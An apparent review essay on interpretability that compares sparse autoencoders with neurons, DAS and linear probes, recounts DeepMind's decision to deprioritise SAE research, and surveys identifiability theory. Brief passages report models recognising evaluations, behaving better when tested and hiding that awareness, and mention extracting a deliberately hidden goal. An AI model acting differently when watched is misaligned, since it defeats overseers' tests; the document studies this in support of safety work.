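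Some of the noise comes from small test sets. The public MCQA test set has 50 questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 6 points if each question counts once. ARC (Easy) has 1,188 test questions, which lowers the standard error to just over 1 point. Mueller and colleagues also did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any method, including DAS.

### Why falling below neurons matters

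DAS was likely to win because it can fit its directions to the target variable. Neurons lack this advantage because, like SAE latents, they exist before anyone supplies a label, and the same masking procedure selects from both. A dictionary with several times as many latents as neurons also gives the mask more features to choose from. Superposition would lead us to expect each neuron to mix several features, so if an SAE had isolated the answer position in a few latents, it should have beaten the neurons easily.

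The SAEs average 7 points below the neurons, and the neurons average 7 points below DAS. So half of the gap between SAEs and DAS does not come from DAS's freedom to learn directions from labels. Mueller and colleagues describe SAEs as high-variance, sometimes close to the best methods and sometimes close to the worst. At the best layer, the SAEs beat the neurons on three variables in Gemma (continent, language and carry), by one point each.

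In the earlier paper *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested four public SAEs for a much smaller model, GPT-2 Small, on RAVEL. They looked for separate sets of latents for a city's country and its continent, with neurons as the baseline and DAS as the upper reference. The SAE latents were no better than the neurons as features for this task.

This is strong evidence against using these SAEs to locate known variables. It is weaker evidence that their atoms point in the wrong directions, because MIB never swaps the SAE's reconstruction error. If every mask is 1, the swapped activation becomes

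h′ = ĥ(c) + [h(b) − ĥ(b)]

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and the bracket holds the base's error. With neurons, setting every mask to 1 replaces the activation exactly.

The table suggests that this matters. For the answer position, the best SAE layer scores below the best layer for whole-activation swaps in all four rows, for example 70% against 74% in Gemma on ARC. The mask could select every latent, so a lossless SAE with a perfectly trained mask should have at least matched the whole swap, apart from chance differences on test data. The shortfall must come from reconstruction error, imperfect mask training, or both. The same causes could account for some of the deficit against neurons, but MIB has no experiment that separates them. To separate them, one could swap the error as well as the latents, or train the masks in several different ways.

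### Newer features on both sides

Shafran and colleagues later trained a mixture of factor analyzers as an unsupervised alternative to SAEs. With the same masking procedure, it did beat the neurons on RAVEL in five of six cases, so an unsupervised decomposition need not do worse than neurons. Where it trailed DAS in Llama, the gap was small. It scored 67.3% on language, against 69.1% for DAS and 56.8% for the SAEs, and 62.8% on country, against 64.1% for DAS and 57.6% for the SAEs.

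The mixture did less well on the answer position in MCQA, scoring 80.2% in Gemma and 70.5% in Llama, compared with 92.0% and 91.7% for DAS. It also scored slightly below the neurons in both models. Restricting the mask to the centres of regions barely lowered scores on RAVEL, but here it cut the Gemma score from 80% to 39%, so the answer position seems to depend on smaller variations within a region.

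Shafran and colleagues trained the mixture on MIB's own inputs, scored it on the validation set, and copied the other methods' scores from Mueller and colleagues, so the methods weren't compared under quite the same conditions. Training an SAE on the same inputs would show how much of the improvement came from the mixture's structure and how much from the data.

On the supervised side, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports a public competition built on MIB. Only one team entered the causal variable track, submitting the two nonlinear extensions of DAS mentioned earlier. The simpler one adds a tanh function, which squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. The other adds a small two-layer network before the tanh and uses that network only during training.

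Both versions raised the average score in Llama from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language. Gains on MCQA were smaller. The version with the network raised the answer-position score from 77% to 81% in Llama and from 78% to 81% in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a smaller model. On the carry, the simpler version scored 53% and ordinary DAS scored 54%. The extra network made little difference overall, so most of the improvement probably doesn't require a very flexible map.

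If these scores hold up, linear DAS understates what supervised search can do on RAVEL, and the gap between supervised search and the SAEs on Llama's country variable grows from 8 points to 20. The organisers call for more controls because flexible features can fit variables that the model doesn't have. An SAE could therefore fall short of the nonlinear score without missing anything the model uses.

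### How much of a DAS subspace survives in a few latents

MIB's masks select latents using only the model's outputs, so an SAE can score low even if it contains better latents than those selected. *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* describes causal sparse distillation, a diagnostic introduced in 2026 that guides the selection by using a working DAS-style subspace as a teacher. Given a fixed, pretrained SAE, the method searches for a small set of latents whose swaps reproduce the effect of swapping the subspace. Its recovery score is the share of the subspace's effect reproduced by swapping only those latents.

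The method still uses labels, because DAS needs them to find the teacher, but it comes closer to measuring what the dictionary contains. It is meant to reduce ε_C, the term in the measured-gap formula for the loss from choosing the wrong latents, without changing the dictionary.

The paper tests the selection procedure on a synthetic benchmark with 16 settings in which the right latents are known. The hard case includes correlated distractors, which are latents that tend to vary with the right ones but don't belong to the variable. The version with an L1 penalty chose all the right latents and no others, for an F1 score of 1.00. Desiderata-based masking failed this test, as did a simpler control based on differences in average activity.

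That failure matters for MIB, which used desiderata-based masking for all its SAE scores. Latents in a real SAE often vary together, so masking may have missed better sets of latents. But the synthetic result doesn't show how many points this may have taken off the SAE scores, and MIB used the same procedure to select neurons.

*Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, a companion paper, looks at why recovery is high in some places and low in others. *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* considers combinations of a model, a site within it and an SAE, drawn from the Gemma and Qwen families, and keeps those where the DAS subspace itself works. Two quantities, both available before running the distillation, predict the recovery score. The first is a cosine that measures how closely the span of the top K atoms lines up with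 the DAS subspace. The second is the stable rank of the decoder. For a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the stable rank is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁²

It is close to 1 if the atoms nearly all lie along one line, and larger if they spread over many directions.

The paper tests these predictors by leaving out one combination at a time, fitting a formula to the rest and predicting the one left out. It measures accuracy by

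R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors)/(sum of squared deviations from the mean)

The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean. Predictions from the two geometric quantities score 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.95, and 0.80 when a whole model is left out at a time. Predictions from model size alone score −2.00, which means their squared error is three times that of guessing the mean.

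Alignment with the DAS subspace unsurprisingly predicts recovery, since atoms that span the subspace can reproduce its swaps. Researchers can use this alignment to estimate recovery at a new site with little compute. The result also suggests that recovery depends on how well a dictionary's atoms align with a particular subspace, and a larger language model doesn't ensure good alignment. At one site in a 27-billion-parameter model, DAS found a working subspace, but a small set of latents could not reproduce it well.

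High recovery can be misleading, so the diagnostic also measures recovery for a random set of latents of the same size as each chosen set. If the random set does about as well, the chosen latents have no special connection to the variable. On MCQA, the chosen latents recovered more than random ones at some sites. On RAVEL, random latents often did so well that the high scores did not support the selection.

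RAVEL's high floor may be part of the reason. DAS reaches 67% on the country variable in Gemma at its best layer, and a swap that does nothing scores at least 50%. If recovery were the ratio of the two accuracies, that swap would recover about 75% of the DAS score. Subtracting the floor from both scores before dividing would remove this effect.

Random controls can also test whether training the dictionary helped. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose latents stay fixed at random vectors and versions whose atoms may move only a short way from their random starting points. The second control is based on the observation that training loss levels off early, while the atoms are still near where they began. The dictionaries have 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the tests include causal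 editing. MIB has no such control for its SAE scores. Masking the latents of an untrained dictionary on the same pairs would show how much of the 54% on Gemma's answer position comes from what the SAE learned and how much comes from a supervised choice among many directions.

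## Linear probes and Google DeepMind's 2025 decision on sparse autoencoders

MIB is a demanding test because swapping the chosen latents has to change the model's output in a specific way. Many practical uses require less. Monitoring a chatbot for misuse, for example, only requires recognising a harmful request from the activations, which a linear probe can do if labelled examples are available. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team compared ordinary linear probes with probes built on SAE latents. The ordinary probes did better, and the team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. The same team had released Gemma Scope, the collection that supplied MIB's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

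### A task chosen to suit sparse autoencoders

The team wanted a task that mattered outside interpretability and on which SAEs might have an advantage. So they trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them out of distribution, on kinds of prompts that were absent from the training data.

Smith and colleagues explain their reasoning by dividing what a probe can learn from its training set into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is specific to the training examples and fails on any new ones. Spurious correlations hold across data from the same source but not elsewhere, while true signal holds everywhere. With enough data a probe can ignore noise, so its out-of-distribution performance depends on how much it relies on true signal rather than spurious correlations.

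An ordinary probe is dense, meaning it can give a weight to every coordinate of the activation, so it can easily fit faint spurious patterns. The team expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger or violence, each with its own latent or small cluster of latents. If so, a probe restricted to a few latents should have picked out those concepts and generalised better than a dense one.

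For training, the researchers combined harmful requests from one public dataset with ordinary instructions from another. They added text to disguise some of the harmful requests, and they turned some harmful-looking prompts into innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a passage. The out-of-distribution set drew on other datasets and used different disguises and innocent tasks. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in the out-of-distribution set. The labels describe the request rather than the model's response, so a disguised harmful request was labelled "harmful" even if the model complied with it.

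The probes use activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model with 9 billion parameters. Each token in a prompt has its own activation, so the team needed a way to combine them. Taking each feature's highest value in the prompt generally worked best, but using only the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well. The team suggests that the model gathers information about the request at that token.

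Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on its activations on general text, not on its own conversations, so they might have lacked latents for things that matter mainly in chat. To give the SAEs a fair chance, the team fine-tuned them on chat data. They also tried training new SAEs on chat data from scratch, resetting some latents before fine-tuning, and mixing the probing prompts into the fine-tuning data, but none of these variations did clearly better on the probing task than plain fine-tuning. In Makelov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 Small, by contrast, training on sentences from the task did improve the dictionaries. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may have been too noisy to show such differences.

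### How the probes scored

The team scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. This surprised the team because the task had looked complicated.

Probes on a single latent were much worse than dense probes and could not even fit the training set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap, according to the summary of the results. Probes on several latents could fit the training set and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. The summary puts the number of latents at about 20, while the body of the post says that five or more already close most of the gap. When the kind of prompt changed, the performance of these probes fell more than the dense probe's,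 although the team had predicted the opposite.

The choice of latents doesn't seem to explain the result. The team got similar scores whether it ranked latents by the difference in their average activity between harmful and harmless prompts or chose them with an L1-penalised regression.

The team also removed the limit on k by training linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x, which let the probes use every active latent. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, this lowered AUROC by only 0.0018 in distribution but by 0.048 out of distribution. The dense probe puts about 1 in 1,000 pairs of out-of-distribution prompts in the wrong order, compared with about 49 in 1,000 for a probe on the reconstruction. Fine-tuning the SAEs reduced the out-of-distribution drop by about a fifth, to 0.039.

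Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAEs discard information about harmful intent. They are probably right, but given the tiny loss on familiar prompts, the reconstructions may still contain the signal that generalizes to new prompts, and the probe may have learned a different direction that separates the training prompts equally well. Training a probe directly on reconstructions of the out-of-distribution prompts would show which happened.

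SAEs did help the team find spurious clues in the data. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks. This led the team to notice that only the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They removed this and similar clues, which probably improved the dense probe too. The comparison is therefore slightly unfair to SAEs, because a dense probe trained on the original data might have generalised less well.

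### What the team decided

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". It would keep SAEs among its tools, and it did not say that other people should stop working on them. Smith and colleagues say the probing results were "not enough to pivot on their own".

The other reasons came from work done in parallel. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs rarely helped with probing. Farrell and colleagues found them worse than simpler methods at making a model forget hazardous biological knowledge, and Wu and colleagues reported poor results for steering in AxBench. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Any one of these results could have come from a badly chosen task, but the team was more concerned that successes against good baselines were so rare, and that most of them involved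 simple concepts, such as whether text is a regular expression (a pattern used to search text).

The evidence from steering has since weakened, because Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that AxBench's method of picking latents contributed substantially to its low scores.

Smith and colleagues were most pessimistic about the hope that a little more work on SAEs would make models easy to understand. They doubted that SAEs or closely related methods would be a "gamechanger" soon, and thought it plausible that these methods never would be. But they said it was very hard to tell which flaws were fundamental and which could be fixed. They recommended that researchers spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

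### Probing on 113 datasets

The study by Kantamneni and colleagues is stronger evidence about probing in general than the DeepMind experiment, because it covers 113 classification tasks instead of one. The two aren't fully independent, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. The study's main results are for Gemma 2 9B, and Kantamneni and colleagues replicated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

The study measures how much a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to an existing set of tools. The existing tools were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to the activations. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method with the highest validation score and recorded its test score. They then added SAE probes to the set and repeated the procedure. With up to 1,024 training examples and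 balanced classes, an SAE probe had the highest validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra tool can lower the test score because it sometimes gets the highest validation score by luck.

Since plentiful, clean data leaves little for a dictionary to add, the study also covers four harder conditions:

- Scarce data, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
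- Unbalanced classes, with positive examples making up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- Noisy labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Covariate shift, in which the test prompts differ from the training prompts. Eight datasets had versions of this kind, for example with prompts translated into another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. Validation scores are a poor guide to test scores under label noise and covariate shift, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those settings. The SAE probe did no better on average under label noise and often generalised worse under covariate shift.

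A latent can seem to fit a task and still fail under covariate shift. In a task to detect whether a sentence mentions a living room, the best latent had a description that matched the task exactly. It scored 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated "living room" into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English phrase and did not respond to the French at all, so it had captured the English expression rather than the idea of a living room.

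They also tested whether spurious latents caused the problem. For three tasks with poor generalisation, they used a language model to rank eight latents by relevance and then dropped the lowest. This raised the score on two of the tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but changing the prompts had lowered scores by much more, so spurious latents explain only a small part of the problem.

### Newer designs and stronger baselines

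The trouble does not seem to lie in early SAE designs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma 2 2B and found that newer designs had slightly higher probing scores, but the trend was not statistically significant. Several of these designs, including TopK and JumpReLU, were meant to reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active latents, but progress on that measure did not reliably improve probing.

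Among SAEs of the same width, those with more active latents per token made better probes. Such SAEs usually also have lower reconstruction error, so better reconstruction may help, but the study did not compare probing scores with reconstruction error directly.

There was also one earlier result in favour of SAEs to explain. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones at detecting misuse related to biology. They took each latent's highest activity across all the tokens in a prompt, and for comparison took the highest value of each coordinate of the activation. The second step makes a weak baseline, because a single coordinate usually has no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns which tokens to read:

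score = Σₜ αₜ(xₜ·v), where αₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, the vector q sets each token's weight, and the probe uses v to predict the property. On 60 of the datasets, SAE probes that pooled over tokens beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. The figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also pool over tokens. It was 2.2% for SAE probes restricted to the last token.

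The most interesting exception came from CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent appeared to respond to ungrammatical text but often disagreed with the labels. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label on 25% of them. On those mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than logistic regression or a probe on 128 latents. Over the whole relabelled test set, all three did about equally well. A latent learned without labels is less likely to reproduce labelling errors than a classifier trained on them. But logistic regression also helped to find the mislabelled sentences, so the dictionary was not essential even here.

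### Four explanations for the DeepMind result

Smith and colleagues suggest four reasons why their sparse probes did badly, and think that a mixture of them is likely.

Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. In that case, a probe on a few SAE latents would do worse than a dense probe, even if the latents corresponded exactly to the model's concepts. Suppose the label depends on the sum of n independent concepts with equal variance, s = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n, and that the directions of these concepts are linearly independent. A dense probe can compute s exactly, because one direction adds up all the concepts. A probe on k latents can add up only k of them, and this partial sum has a correlation of √(k/n) with s. With 100 concepts and 20 latents, the correlation is about 0.45.

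Better training would not fix this, and the team regards it as a possible fundamental problem, since people want to find concepts like harmful intent. Another explanation might be that "harmful" is a vague word that people label according to their own values, but the team finds that hard to reconcile with how well the linear probe transferred to other datasets.

A second possibility is that harmful intent is simple, but the SAE has not learned the underlying concepts cleanly, as with the living-room latent. Or the dictionary may be missing some of the relevant directions, so the probe has to approximate them with latents for other concepts. The loss from reconstruction fits this explanation well. Better SAEs could in principle fix both problems.

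The last and least convincing of the four explanations is that the dictionary may represent spurious patterns just as well as true ones, so a sparse probe would not favor the true ones. Someone could fix this by reading the latents' descriptions and removing the irrelevant latents. But the team had already used SAEs to clean the data, which should have had much the same effect, and Kantamneni and colleagues gained only a little by removing latents.

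### Whether a perfect dictionary could fail the test

The decision led to an argument on X, which Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, later copied into the comments under the post. Tom McGrath objected that unsupervised learning is extremely powerful and the only way to learn something new. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that researchers had hoped SAEs would lead to new discoveries, represent concepts crisply and, ideally, decompose activations completely. He said the probing experiment tested the last two hopes, and that using SAEs to find the unexpected remained promising.

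Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and denied that it tested SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing, he thought sparse probes might generalise no better than dense ones.

Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications, the known defects of SAEs and the shortage of convincing successes, not this experiment alone. But he still counted the experiment against SAEs. He would have accepted a result slightly worse than a linear probe's, but he thought a large gap implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck".

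Marks accepted that poor reconstruction and unclear latents are evidence against SAEs in particular. He argued that doing worse than linear probes is different if people use the probe only as a classifier and never examine its direction. Such a probe is ordinary machine learning, so its success suggests that the task did not need interpretability. Arthur Conmy, another member of the DeepMind team, agreed with most of this and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly. He still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort researchers had put into them.

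Marks seems to be right on the narrow point, since the equal-weights example above shows that a dictionary can be complete and still lose when k is small. But his objection doesn't cover the probes on the SAE's reconstruction. A lossless SAE would have matched the dense probe there, so the loss of 0.048 is evidence of a defect in these particular SAEs.

Another commenter on the post argued that the model's concept may differ from the one in the labels. Suppose the model represents what the commenter calls "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the datasets define it. If both are yes-or-no properties and each holds for half of the prompts, they differ on 1% of prompts. A sparse probe could rely on the model's concept and score almost perfectly in training. Out of distribution, the two concepts could differ much more often, especially in a test set full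 of prompts that look harmful but aren't. The probe would then score worse even though the SAE had correctly identified what the model represents.

The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, for example whether it will refuse a request. DeepMind deliberately ignored refusals when labelling the data. That is sensible for a monitor, which has to catch harmful requests that get past the model's defences, but the experiment therefore provides little evidence about variables the model uses. Although the dense probe succeeded, later layers may not use the direction it found.

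Marks would prefer tests in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had run such a test with a method called SHIFT, on a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and tends to rely on their gender. They removed the latents that looked related to gender. They did this without any labelled data that separated gender from profession, which a supervised search for gender would need. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, and Marks concedes that the task is therefore easier than he had thought. Another commenter doubted that researchers would often lack labelled data in practice if they put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability.

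### Later changes in priorities

In December 2025, the DeepMind team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and recommended work on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which have a clear result and stand in for the eventual goal, and it tries simple methods first.

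The Google DeepMind researchers regret spending much of 2024 judging SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity. Nobody expected the reconstruction error to reach zero or knew how low it had to be, so it was unclear what a given reduction meant. They now think that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that a researcher with a definite question does better to build a dataset for it. As evidence that SAEs help with discovery, they cite representations of which entities a model knows facts about, and the extraction of a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

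Nanda and colleagues' main example of a definite question comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple steering method, although Nanda and colleagues say they would have expected SAEs to make such an abstract concept easier to steer. In favour of SAEs, they cite Nguyen and colleagues, who found that SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, but the advantage disappeared when the data was only in English.

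Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, and its work on dictionaries was part of that effort. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. Another is a growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved. These reasons for working on urgent problems don't show whether a dictionary could match supervised search.

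Anthropic has also continued to develop unsupervised methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, including Marks (2026), train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both start as copies of the model under study and are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards accurate reconstruction. Like an SAE, the method aims to reconstruct activations, but it uses text instead of latents. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. MIB's masks select from a fixed list of latents, so they could not be applied to written descriptions without some change to the benchmark.

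In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire proposes a more radical response to the difficulties with dictionaries, which is to study a network's own neurons directly. He argues that much of the classic evidence for superposition had other causes, such as flaws in the architecture of early image models. After making ordinary improvements to one of those models, without changing its size or training data, he finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. He presents this view as a working hypothesis. MIB supports it only loosely, because the neurons that beat SAE latents there were coordinates of the residual stream, not units inside a layer.

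## The argument that an objective without the target cannot find it

The gaps measured so far could all come from flaws in particular SAEs. A more general argument holds that no training method can reliably close the gap if its loss depends only on activations. It has three premises:

1. Many different sets of latents can produce exactly the same distribution of activations, so activations alone don't determine which set is right.
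2. The variables a model computes with depend on what its later layers do with an activation, and an activation-only objective has no term for that.
3. When a researcher picks a target variable, the choice adds information that the loss doesn't contain.

All of these are true in some form, but they support different conclusions, and none shows that a dictionary will miss the variables in a real language model.

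### Why activations alone do not determine the latents

Statisticians met this problem in factor analysis, which treats observed data as a mixture of hidden quantities and tries to recover them. Suppose that s₁ and s₂ are hidden, independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that we observe x = Us, where U is a rotation. The probability density of x is

p(x) = (1/2π) exp(−½‖Uᵀx‖²) = (1/2π) exp(−½‖x‖²)

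The two expressions are equal because a rotation doesn't change the length of a vector. The second doesn't contain U, so every rotation gives the same density. A plot of the data would show a round cloud with no preferred direction, and more data would only make the cloud rounder.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, also explain the problem by counting. Means and covariances determine a normal distribution. A set of n variables has about n²/2 distinct covariances, but the mixing matrix has n² unknown entries.

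They call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. One of their non-identifiable models is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1 and σ = 1 from μ = 2 and σ = 2.

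The rotation problem goes away if the hidden variables are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed. Such variables can be identified from their linear mixtures, up to order, sign and scale, which is the basis of independent component analysis (ICA). A sum of independent variables tends to look more normal than the variables themselves, so the directions along which the data look least normal are the original ones. This is encouraging for dictionaries, since a variable that is usually zero is far from normal. But basic ICA assumes as many observed coordinates as hidden variables, and an SAE has many more latents than coordinates, so recovery requires further assumptions about sparsity.

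If the mixing is nonlinear, independence isn't enough, whatever the distributions of the hidden variables. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this in 1999, slightly generalising a construction that Darmois had published in 1952. The setting is x = f(s), where the hidden variables s are independent, f is smooth and invertible, and there are as many observed variables as hidden ones. The data points are independent draws from a single distribution. For two observed variables, the construction defines

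z = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ their weight, z is their weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so height and z are independent. Together they determine weight. Height and z therefore qualify as independent components that generated the data, whatever the real causes were. Starting from weight would give a different pair that qualifies equally well. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this case absurd because any observed variable could count as an independent component.

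Assuming more about the distribution of the hidden variables doesn't help. We can stretch height and z separately until each has the distribution we assumed, and they stay independent. The construction gives independent components even when the true sources were dependent. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that for independent data points, no fixed prior on the sources is enough for identifiability.

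*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar theorem about image models that try to give each property of a scene, such as an object's shape or colour, its own coordinate. Let z be a vector of at least two independent hidden variables, each with a density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. (Formally, all the partial derivatives of f are nonzero almost everywhere.)

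1. Replace each coordinate of z with its cumulative probability, which gives independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each of these into a standard normal variable with the inverse of the normal distribution function.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. The variables mix, but the round cloud keeps its shape, so they are still independent and standard normal.
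4. Undo the normal transformation, and then the cumulative one.

For example, take two hidden variables that are already uniform between 0 and 1, and rotate by 45 degrees. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) after the normal transformation, (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation, and (0.82, 0.82) after mapping back to the uniform scale. Changing only the first variable, from 0.9 to 0.5, moves the result to (0.5, 0.5), so both coordinates change.

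Suppose a method recovers z perfectly from the data. A second generative process, whose hidden variables are f(z), first undoes f and so produces exactly the same data. The method has only the data, so it must give the same answer in both cases and gets one of them wrong. Locatello and colleagues later stressed in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that this remains true with infinite data.

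### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that recovery can't be guaranteed without assumptions, but it may still be possible. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. They argue that assumptions are needed both in the method, so that it prefers certain solutions, and about the data, so that those solutions are the true ones.

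The same study trained more than 12,000 models, using six unsupervised methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the study found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. This fits the theorem, but it could also mean that the six methods made the wrong assumptions for these images.

Other researchers have looked for strong enough assumptions. One option is to stop treating data points as independent draws. If each hidden variable has enough structure over time and is sufficiently non-normal, it can be recovered even after nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the true variables are independent of one another at every time lag, which gives many more constraints than independence at a single moment. A language model's activations are ordered by token, but the standard SAE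 loss adds up one term per activation, so shuffling the activations wouldn't change it.

Gresele and colleagues restrict the mixing function instead. They require different sources to move the data in directions at right angles to one another, which excludes a large class of counterexamples. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles.

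Some structure can be recovered under weaker assumptions. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* that if two groups of observed variables depend on partly different latents, a method can separate the latents they share from those that influence only one group. This probably helps little in a residual stream, where a typical feature is spread over many coordinates. If every coordinate depends on every latent, all groups of coordinates depend on the same latents, and the method has nothing to separate.

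An SAE also makes assumptions that block the constructions used in these proofs. Joshi and colleagues point out that if an encoder r and a decoder q reconstruct the data, then for any invertible function a, the encoder a⁻¹∘r and the decoder q∘a reconstruct it equally well. This is correct for a reconstruction loss alone, but an SAE's linear decoder rules out most nonlinear choices of a, and its sparsity term penalises most linear ones. For example, rotating the latent vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). If the decoder rotates back, the reconstruction is unchanged, but the number of active latents rises from 1 to 2 and the L1 penalty from 1 to 1.41.

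Joshi and colleagues accept that sparsity is a useful assumption. They object to SAEs only because several sparse dictionaries can reach similar losses. This claim is weaker than that of the theorems, because the right dictionary can still have a slightly lower loss than the others.

Matching DAS also does not require full recovery, because the chosen atoms only have to span the right subspace. Joshi and colleagues require even less for a linear classifier, since it can undo any invertible linear mixing of the latents. Mixtures are harmful when they combine the target with other variables.

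So this premise supports only the strictest reading of "in principle", which requires an unsupervised method to work on every possible distribution of activations. No dictionary can do that, but one may still work on the activations of actual language models, depending on whether the models' variables are sparse in the right way.

### Two models with the same activations

Even if sparsity determines the latents uniquely, they may not be the variables the model computes with. For example, let each activation be a pair (u, v), where u and v are independent and each is zero 90% of the time and positive otherwise. A sparse dictionary with two latents will use the two axes as its atoms, because this needs only 0.2 active latents per input on average. With the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) as atoms, the average would be 0.38, because almost any input with a nonzero u or v would need both latents,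 even if latents could take negative values.

Suppose the later layers use u and v only to compute A = u + v and B = u − v, and the output depends on A and B. The base input has the activation (1, 0), so A = 1 and B = 1. The counterfactual has the activation (0, 3), so A = 3 and B = −3. An interchange intervention on A should set A to 3 and leave B at 1.

| Part of the activation replaced | Result | A | B |
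|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| u | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| v | (1, 3) | 4 | −2 |
| Both u and v | (0, 3) | 3 | −3 |
| The part along (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |

Only the swap along the diagonal gives the right result. DAS can find this direction because its loss depends on what the later layers do. With the dictionary, we can swap only u, v or both, and none of these works. Swapping both sets A to 3 but also changes B.

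If A and B can be read exactly from the output, a swap along the diagonal succeeds on every pair of inputs. Swapping latents succeeds only when both inputs have the activation (0, 0), which happens in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of random pairs. The gap G is therefore about 34 points, even though the dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly and we have chosen the best latents. A linear probe could still recover A by giving both latents a weight of 1, so the dictionary contains all the information about A without isolating it.

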